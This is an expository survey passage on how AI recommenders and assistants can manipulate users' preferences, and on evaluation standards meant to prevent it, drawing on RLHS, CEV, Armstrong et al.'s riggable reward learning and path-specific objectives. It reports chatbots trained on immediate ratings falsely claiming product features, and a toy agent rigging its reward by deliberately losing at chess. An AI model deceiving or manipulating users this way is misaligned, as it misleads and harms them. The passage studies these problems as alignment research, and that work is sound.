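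The remaining effect runs in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon can miss the harm its influence does. In the clickbait example, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, so she gets less out of everything she is shown afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that repeatedly plans two or more steps ahead chooses news, because its score then includes the effect of her disillusionment. Final reward also favours news, since a disillusioned user judges the recommendations more harshly in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked.

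Even a long horizon accounts only for negative effects that occur before it ends. If the clickbait system runs for a fixed number of steps, its best real-time policy shows news until the final step and then shows clickbait, because the disillusionment comes after the run ends.

Together, the three effects can make influence optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence takes two steps to set up, loses 10 points at each, and then brings rewards that shrink by one point per step. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Different kinds of influence also have different thresholds, so a developer who lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait may make encouraging addiction optimal. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and say that whether real recommenders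 discover such long-term strategies is still an open empirical question.

### Looking one step ahead

The myopic standard uses the shortest possible horizon. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and ignores all later rewards. If influencing a person's preferences benefits the agent only by raising later rewards, a myopic agent should have no incentive to do it.

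This protects natural Bob, since showing him the content scores −100 now and doing nothing scores 10. But if something else turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him that way, just as an agent that relearns his preferences would. The clickbait system is also myopic. A chatbot trained on ratings of single answers is myopic too, in a sense, and it can still flatter a user within one reply. An agent that can't plan is also less useful. For example, a tutor that ignored everything beyond the next answer would never set a hard exercise.

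It can also be difficult to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video according to a prediction of how long the user would keep watching during that session. In simplified form, such a system works like this:

1. A model predicts, for this user and each candidate video, the watch time for the rest of the session.
2. The system shows the video with the highest prediction.
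3. Developers retrain the model on the sessions that result, and the cycle starts again.

At each step, the system picks the option with the highest current prediction. But retraining estimates how well the current policy does over whole sessions, and picking the highest prediction then improves on that policy. Alternating these two steps is a standard reinforcement-learning method called policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that does best over the entire session, including any influence whose benefits come later in it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon is the longest one in the metric, but add that poor predictions, changing audiences and the filters that platforms apply afterwards may all weaken the effect.

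### Simulating hindsight

The best recent argument for judging in hindsight addresses a narrower problem than Bob's. People usually rate an assistant's advice before they have seen its consequences, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

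An evaluator can estimate how well things will go for the user in two ways. The foresight value is the expected utility according to the user's beliefs after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. An assistant can raise the foresight value by lying about a product, but the lie doesn't change the separate model's estimate of that product. The model may still make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its advice to exploit them.

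In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, who has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The customer talks to the chatbots of two stores, decides what, if anything, to buy, and says which store served it better. In ordinary RLHF, the customer gives this judgment straight away. In the hindsight version, it first learns whether what it bought meets the requirement.

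The researchers score the outcome separately from the customer's opinion. Buying nothing earns 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature earns −1. A suitable purchase earns the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice earns 1. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with both kinds of feedback:

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
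|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were pleased but bought the wrong product. Feedback given in hindsight removed most of the incentive to make such claims, even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

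Liang and colleagues found the same result with people. They had 200 participants shop with chatbots built on Llama-3-8B, half using one trained with ordinary RLHF and half using one trained with the hindsight version. Immediate ratings out of 5 were almost equal, averaging 3.74 for the RLHF chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight chatbot. After participants learned what they had bought, the RLHF chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the RLHF chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight chatbot, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, were 64% and 23%. The purchases were brief and hypothetical, but the drop in the RLHF chatbot's ratings is hard to explain except by misleading advice.

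Hindsight protects people only against problems the simulation reveals to them. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The store had one at $950 and another at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no way of knowing about the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which evaluators learn only about the option they chose.

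None of this tests whether hindsight works when the person judging has changed. In *RLHS*, each user has one fixed set of preferences, so the shopper who wants 8K resolution before the conversation still wants it afterwards. In DR-MDP terms, the chatbot changes one part of the shopper's cognitive state, her beliefs about the product, and the outcome corrects those beliefs. Bob's case is different because learning the facts doesn't undo the change in him. If developers show Bob the conspiracy theorist exactly how his life has turned out, he will approve of it. Alice, eating badly and no longer worried, may approve too, even after reading her medical results.

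Some newer methods for training agents avoid the difficulty by using hindsight without a human verdict. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rescoring a recorded action using information about its result, for example that an attempt to take an apple from a cabinet succeeded. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "hindsight teacher" is likewise given both the task and what the action led to. Whether the agent is holding the apple doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the difficulty returns when the outcome is partly a change in the person who has to assess it.

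Developers could simulate Bob's life as a conspiracy theorist and ask him to judge it before the system has shown him anything else, while he still finds the prospect appalling. He would then know where the policy leads, and the preferences he would have after converting would not count. This would also have spared Derek, if a preview of the poet's life had been vivid enough to put him off. But it again gives the final say to the person's starting preferences, so a man who begins as a conspiracy theorist could watch the same simulation and approve of it.

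## Judging by idealised preferences

The standards discussed so far all rely on the judgement of some version of Bob who may actually exist, and any of those versions may be misinformed or already manipulated. Philosophers have long suggested relying instead on the preferences a person would have if he knew the relevant facts, had thought about them properly and made no errors of reasoning. An idealised Bob like this may never exist, but his preferences could still serve as the standard for the agent's behaviour.

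### From ideal observers to ideal advisers

The writer crazy88, who co-wrote a LessWrong forum post about these theories, traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good is what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him.

Roderick Firth's 1952 version is about right and wrong, not one person's good. In it, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth leaves moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular. Because the observer has no special concern for Bob, Firth's theory is better suited to asking whether an AI system acts rightly towards everyone than to asking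 whether it serves its user.

Richard Brandt described a similar observer in 1959, but in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he turned to the individual's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without being told what to value. Alice's craving for fast food might fade if she kept picturing what it does to her health, but if it didn't, Brandt would count it as rational.

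There is a difficulty with simply asking what a fully informed person would want, which is that he has different needs. In an example from crazy88's post, someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but his fully informed self knows already and has no wish to look. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser:

1. Start with the actual person, A.
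2. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about himself, his circumstances, his history and the laws of nature. He is now A+.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, supposing that he were about to find himself in A's condition and circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would help, even though Lonnie will find them unpleasant. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

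Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's advice is based on those facts. An evaluator may therefore be able to discover the dehydration without working out everything that Lonnie-Plus would think. But Railton defines what is good for a person at a particular time, and sets aside the issues that arise when the person's interests change. Since the relevant facts include the person's tastes, idealising Bob before and after he sees the conspiracy content could produce two advisers who disagree.

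### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses a related idea to propose what a superintelligent AI should do. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, extends this to harder questions and to the whole of humanity. It asks what people would want under four changes:

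- **If they knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would prefer a simpler one after another week's thought.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. His volition doesn't include the killing.
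- **If they had grown up further together.** People affect one another's values, so the procedure shouldn't extrapolate each person as if he made his decisions alone in a padded cell.

The AI then acts only where the results agree enough, and it also extrapolates people's wishes about how it should extrapolate. Yudkowsky describes three things that can weaken a result. "Spread" means the person could end up wanting any of several things. "Muddle" means his wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

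He suggests that distant selves should find it much easier to forbid things than to demand them. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have. Later in the essay, he treats such rules as ones humanity might adopt, not necessarily as part of the starting design.

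### One reward function for the whole trajectory

Carroll and colleagues express the general idea as the privileged-reward objective:

U_PR(ξ) = Σ R_θ\*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here θ\* is the cognitive state that the evaluator regards as correct, even if the person is never in it. The formula is the initial-reward standard with θ\* in place of θ₀. They count CEV among the proposals that implicitly use such an objective, along with methods that correct human feedback for cognitive biases.

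Suppose that R_θ\* gives *a* points to each step on which Bob's system does nothing, and *b* points to each step on which it shows him conspiracy content. The best policy never shows the content if *b* is less than *a*, as when θ\* is θ_natural, and always shows it if *b* is greater, as when θ\* is θ_influenced. An idealised Bob might give quite different numbers, but the best policy depends only on which of the two is larger. Whoever chooses θ\* therefore decides whether the system should show Bob the content.

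Theories of idealisation are meant to spare the evaluator this decision by deriving θ\* from the facts. If Bob became a conspiracy theorist by believing false claims, then a Bob who knew they were false would presumably lose interest. However, an evaluator who believed the claims would include them among the facts that ideal Bob knows. Knowing the truth might not settle the matter either. Bob may have made his closest friends among conspiracy theorists, and full information doesn't determine how he would weigh those friendships against being wrong about the world.

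This approach can usefully distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no standard can distinguish them by that structure alone. But an evaluator who fixes θ\* can use facts that the model leaves out, such as how conspiracy content and exercise affect people, and so can side with natural Bob and energised Diana.

### What an idealised judge can correct

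The best reason to idealise preferences is that it explains how a preference can be mistaken, rather than just different from an earlier or later one. Alice has been soothed into eating badly, and she sincerely approves of her assistant. If she approves only because she doesn't appreciate the damage to her health, she would withdraw her approval if she were informed. Similarly, the shopper in the test by Liang and colleagues never heard about a cheaper dishwasher, which an ideal adviser would have known about.

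Idealisation can also discount desires that a manipulator has planted, provided that the person would lose them if she learned how she got them. Relearning her preferences every day can't filter out these desires.

Yudkowsky also wants an AI to allow for moral progress. He observes that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and that practices that seem normal now may appall people later. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition of CEV, imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to produce glorious deaths in battle. They could have left room for correction by asking it what they would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. This differs from telling the AI to follow whatever people come to value, since values can also change for the worse.

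How far this case extends depends on what kind of mistake the person has made. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Alfred already cares about conscious animals, so learning this fact is enough to correct him. Betty feels passionate about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from a wish to impress a friend. That fact alone doesn't show that her feelings are mistaken, because plenty of worthwhile commitments began as attempts to impress someone. Carlsmith suspects that much of the theory's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's, where the person already has clear aims and is wrong only about how to achieve them.

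In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) focuses on things that are good for someone without reference to any other interest. Zhuang argues that for these interests Railton's account either struggles to explain why the person should care about the adviser's verdict or becomes circular. Lonnie's case avoids this difficulty because he drinks in order to feel better. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and it is much less clear which fact could show that he is mistaken.

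### Whether anyone could be fully informed

crazy88's post summarises several objections that David Sobel raised to full-information theories in 1994. People's outlooks change, so idealising someone at different times produces many advisers, who may disagree. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary. Combining their advice requires a way to compare the strength of their wishes, which is the original problem with Bob's different selves.

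Sobel also doubts that one adviser could know enough. He argues that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make someone unable to experience another without bias. In Bob's case, knowing what it is like to believe the conspiracies may require believing them, which a fully informed Bob can't do. Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new outlook may be very different from having lived it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser accustomed to perfection might also decide that the original person, with all their limitations, would be better off dead.

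Connie Rosati, who called these "ideal advisor" theories in 1995, also questioned the adviser's authority. She argued that people take in information through the personalities they already have, and that absorbing all of it might turn someone into a person whose approval the original person has no particular reason to want.

crazy88 and a co-author reply with a "parliamentary" model, inspired by a proposal of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Developers would simulate versions of a person that had developed from different starting times along different paths, then let them vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the voting produces one decision from many voices. The post accepts that members may still misjudge lives they haven't lived, that choosing them at random might seat a majority who had gone mad, and that the worry about being better off dead remains.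 The model also needs a voting rule, and whoever writes the rule decides how much each self counts.

A comment under the post outlines a different method, which doesn't require anyone to live anything:

1. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions.
2. It separates what she ultimately wants from what she believes about the world.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones.
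4. It runs the model again to see what she would choose.

If she is about to drink a glass of bleach believing it is water, the revised model chooses water. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting coherent wants from it would be hard.

The post also makes a more general defence. Railton's theory is supposed to define what is good for a person, so it must give a plausible answer in every case. A version of CEV for one individual only has to help an AI discover what is good for her, so it can tolerate some errors. That is a sensible way to treat an evaluation standard, but it assumes that something other than the procedure determines what is good for her. If her good is whatever the procedure produces, the procedure can't make errors about it.

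### Procedures that lead to different selves

Carlsmith's main objection is to step 2 of the commenter's method. Human beliefs, values and habits are tangled together, unlike a machine's goal and beliefs, which a programmer might write separately. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into coherent values. But nobody can tell the procedure to preserve the person's real values, because this theory defines her real values as the procedure's result.

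The choice of procedure can therefore decide the result. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If full information includes reading the novel, her ideal self may be an egoist. She could reasonably call the effect brainwashing before reading it, but she would call it insight afterwards. Conspiracy content built from true but carefully selected facts would raise the same question about Bob. The order in which someone reads books and has experiences might also affect the result, even if they eventually get through all of them.

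It is hard to identify a procedure for idealising preferences that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but theorists usually add empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood, and each addition reflects a value judgement. The evaluator could use the procedure Bob prefers, but he may be undecided or prefer one that leads him straight into the conspiracy forums. Treating his preference as final also rules out the possibility that he is mistaken about which procedure is best. To find out which procedure an idealised Bob would prefer, she would already need a procedure for idealising him. The resulting Bob's approval proves little, since successful brainwashing can also produce someone who approves of it.

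It isn't obvious how much reflection is enough. If ten copies of Bob thinking for a thousand years would make a good judge, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would seem to make a better one.

Carlsmith considers the reply that reasonable ways of idealising preferences might converge, or at least agree about a good deal. For example, few plausible idealised versions of anyone would devote themselves to eating bricks, so almost anyone who did so would be making a mistake. Arbital uses a similar idea to limit what an AI should do. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would object to it, but it should leave pizza toppings alone if people would still disagree about them.

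This is a good reply up to a point, because it lets an evaluator mark an agent down when the person would object under every plausible way of idealising them. It is least helpful in the hardest cases, such as Derek's. His idealised selves might well disagree about whether an unhappy life as a poet was worth it, and it isn't obvious that further thought would lead them to agree.

Carlsmith himself suggests treating idealised selves as possible advisers, whom a person may follow or reject. Someone who discovered that his ideal self resembled Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, wouldn't have to accept Voldemort's values. If he is right, θ\* has authority over Bob only because some actual person, with actual preferences, has chosen to give it.

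### Out of reach, and away from θ\*

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the cognitive states that Firth and Yudkowsky describe. That alone doesn't rule out the formula, which needs the numbers that R_θ\* assigns. Those numbers can be well defined even if nobody is ever in θ\*, just as a teacher can mark an exam against correct answers that no pupil found.

However, a very remote θ\* is less clearly connected to the person it is meant to represent. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers incomprehensible patterns of light to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why. It would be strange to decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had such a brain, and Carlsmith asks what makes humans different. Yudkowsky thinks a friend helping Fred shouldn't extrapolate beyond what Fred would readily agree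 to, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He doesn't apply the same limit to a superintelligence, whose predictions might be far more reliable than a friend's.

A correct θ\* also doesn't guarantee that the agent moves the person towards it. Suppose the evaluator decides that ambitious Derek has thought things through, and sets θ\* to his cognitive state. The agent then pushes him out of that state, as it does under the initial-reward standard. Carroll and colleagues list this possibility among the weaknesses of privileged reward.

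A defender can answer that θ\* is a standard for judging the person's life, and that his own preferences needn't end up matching it. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids, not to acquire complete knowledge of physiology. An informed Alice might even prefer that her assistant not dwell on a frightening statistic she could do nothing about.

That seems right for Lonnie, but an agent could satisfy the wishes of people's reflective selves while making the people themselves less reflective. R_θ\* scores only actions and states of the outside world, so it can't directly penalise the agent for this. And if the evaluator had chosen the wrong θ\*, the people best placed to notice the mistake would have become less able to notice it.

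### Estimating θ\*

Nobody can observe θ\*, so any real evaluation has to use an estimate of R_θ\*. One approach is to assume a model of how people go wrong and use it to infer what they want from their behaviour. The results depend heavily on the model. Carroll and colleagues mention that a method that assumes competence might infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose. Likewise, a man who keeps clicking on conspiracy videos may want them, or may be clicking against his better judgement. Carroll and colleagues also cite work showing that learning human biases is impossible in general. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about which choices are errors, and in Bob's case that amounts to deciding what he ought to want.

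Another approach is to inform people and then ask them what they prefer. Railton warns that giving someone the information and abilities he needs to identify his interests may change the psychology being measured, and that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect their answers. He doesn't think this justifies scepticism, since many measurements disturb what they measure, but he says a theory of the disturbance is needed. For an evaluator, that theory would have to distinguish disturbing someone's preferences from improving them.

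Developers can also reintroduce present values when they check the result. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which the Greeks build a CEV procedure, look at its output before switching it on, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Overriding the output would mean programming in their own values after all. But if they refused to look, they couldn't tell moral progress from a fault in the procedure, and a fault could be catastrophic. Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person sees the output and can only approve or reject it. This limits the influence of the inspector's values, but the decision is still made by someone with present-day values.

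The difficulty grows with what Yudkowsky calls distance. An evaluator can confirm that Fred wants box B by opening both boxes in front of him, and she can show Alice her medical results and ask again about the burgers. But Yudkowsky also suggests that later generations might regard some of today's normal practices as crimes, such as sending children to school. No one can show today's parents a fact that would settle whether schooling is a crime. An evaluator who rejects an estimate of θ\* because it implies that schooling is wrong may be correcting an obvious error, or she may be doing what the Greeks would have done.

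## Judging by the preferences people would have had without the agent

An evaluator can estimate what the actual Bob would have wanted if the agent had left him alone, instead of what an ideal Bob would want. Bob's preferences can still change as he grows older, makes friends and reads the news, and the agent has to follow those changes. It gets no credit for satisfying preferences that it produced itself. The approach is meant to avoid locking Bob into his starting preferences without rewarding the agent for giving him ones that are easier to satisfy.

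*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change it, just as Alice's assistant can't change what she wanted at the start. If the designer instead specifies whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can put an easy one there itself. The designer could also specify the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

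### Three kinds of reward learning

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. A history, h, is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process, ρ, gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), once the history is complete. The agent's actions are part of h, so they may affect which reward function it learns.

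In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the reward function of whichever career the parent names. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's, R_D, yields 1.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the world fix the reward function and the agent only discovers them. Write μ for an environment the agent might be in, including how each parent would answer. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every R and every complete h

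P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

The agent's actions can then change what it knows about μ, but they can't change what η assigns to μ.

A process is **unriggable** if the agent can't shift the result on average. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m in the history, the expected value

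Σ P(h | h_m, π) e(h), summed over all complete histories h

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is **riggable**. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The same child can face any of the three, depending on what the parents would say:

| The child's beliefs about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
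| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so its choice of parent doesn't change the odds. But in a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's career isn't settled until it chooses which parent to ask. If the child knows it lives in that world, it can get the career it prefers by choosing the parent who would name it.

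### Why unriggable learning is not enough

An agent can completely reverse an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function gives 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance of ending up with the reward function for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the reward functions and then lose.

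An audit of averages could miss a similar change in people. If a recommender turned half its left-wing users right-wing and an equal number of right-wing users left-wing, the average political view would stay the same.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every complete history (Theorem 4). Constructing the counterpart may require enlarging the set of environments the agent considers, but it doesn't change the agent's predictions. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess process has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which the agent also loses on purpose. Uninfluenceable learning stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but the designer still has to make sure the goal is good.

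An agent sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows a policy that is guaranteed to do worse than some other policy under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whichever career it ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father and becoming a doctor. Yet asking her is one point worse under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, so the child is making this sacrifice. An agent with an unriggable process never does. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling means replacing the reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages.

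### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

The envelope's third instruction gives a general recipe. It starts from any learning process ρ, however riggable, and a default policy π, such as doing nothing:

1. For each environment μ, work out which histories the default policy would produce.
2. Work out which reward functions ρ would learn from those histories.
3. Use the resulting probabilities as the rule η for that environment.

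In symbols, P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ), summed over complete histories h. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the recipe on a grid of twelve squares. An agent starts one step from its father and two from its mother, with money on the square above and a stethoscope on the square below. Under R_B the money is worth 10, under R_D the stethoscope is worth 1, and every move costs 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives both reward functions equal weight until then. The counterfactual agent uses a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its reward function is whatever she would say. The researchers treated her answer as correct and trained both agents with Q-learning:

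| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each parent, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the mother always says banker, so the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent first walks to the mother and back, because R_B gets full weight only once she has answered. In the second case, asking anyone would leave the ordinary agent with the less rewarding R_D, so it asks nobody and takes the money, which is worthless to a doctor. In the third case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and goes wrong whenever he and the mother disagree.

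The true scores favour the counterfactual agent because the researchers built it to follow the mother and then scored both agents by her answer. The ordinary agent's mistakes are still informative. An assistant would make the second mistake if it refused to ask Alice whether she still wanted her diet, because a new answer would be harder to satisfy.

The recipe also limits how much people can change the process once it is running. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

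### The natural-shifts and constrained standards

Carroll and colleagues apply the same idea to people whose preferences change. Their natural-shifts objective scores each step with the reward functions the person might have had at that time under the inaction policy, π_noop, weighted by their probabilities:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Bob starts in θ_natural, he would stay there if the agent did nothing, so R_natural scores every step and the best policy is never to show him conspiracy content. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to θ_natural after one step if the agent did nothing. R_influenced then scores only the first step, and the best policy is to show him the content once and then stop. This is a clear improvement on the initial-reward standard, which would keep him a conspiracy theorist for as long as the agent runs.

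The improvement disappears if the agent replans at every step, because each step is then treated as the first. To avoid this, the evaluator has to keep the same start date for the natural evolution.

The natural-shifts standard can still give an agent an influence incentive. Without the agent, Derek would keep his ambition and never act on it, so the standard scores every step by his ambitious preferences, and the agent pushes him into poetry, as it does under the initial-reward standard. Similarly, a recommender serves clickbait indefinitely, because the standard scores it by the preferences the user would have had without it, and that user never became disillusioned.

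Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider a constrained standard. The agent maximises real-time reward, but may use only policies that leave the natural reward evolution exactly as it was:

maximise the expected value of Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ is the sequence of the person's cognitive states. Under this rule, the agent leaves Bob and Derek alone and gives the news reader ordinary news. Under both standards, the agent also leaves Diana on her couch.

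### Ignoring one route to reward

A recommendation can earn clicks by suiting a user's tastes, or by changing those tastes in ways that make later clicks more likely. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent only on the first effect. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z, which is hard to write a reward function for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be delicate in this sense.

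To score an action *a*, the designer chooses a default action *ā* and estimates Z_ā, the values that the delicate part would take after *ā*. The score is the total reward that would follow if the agent took *a* and the robust part responded normally, while the delicate part behaved as though the agent had taken *ā*. Changing the delicate part can't raise this score, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

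The designer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule of thumb for how Z usually changes, or by holding Z fixed. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are versions of this method, including current-reward-function optimisation, which holds the reward function fixed.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate and the designer holds it fixed at "on the path", the short path appears to earn nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

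Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since the agent responds to changes it did not seek. But when preferences change, the agent may exploit a change it caused by accident. Removing the incentive to control Z makes people safe only if Z is stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare something stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling.

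They then tested the method in a simulated recommender whose users are not stable in this sense. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. All three ways of estimating the delicate state slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. None stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which changes their preferences whether or not the system gains from the change.

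### Penalising shifts in a recommender

If removing the incentive isn't enough, developers can penalise the change itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried this with simulated users. Each user chose from lists of items, favouring those that matched their current preferences. Their preferences then drifted towards ones that would be easier to satisfy with the recommendations they expected. The researchers made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

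They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network received only the lists and the choices, as a real platform would, and learned to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. It also needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

For the natural evolution, the researchers used the preferences that people would develop under random recommendations. They then scored the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by the initial ones, and by the natural ones. Unpenalised systems maximised only the first score, while penalised systems maximised all three with equal weight. With direct access to the simulated users, the systems earned these totals on average:

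| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

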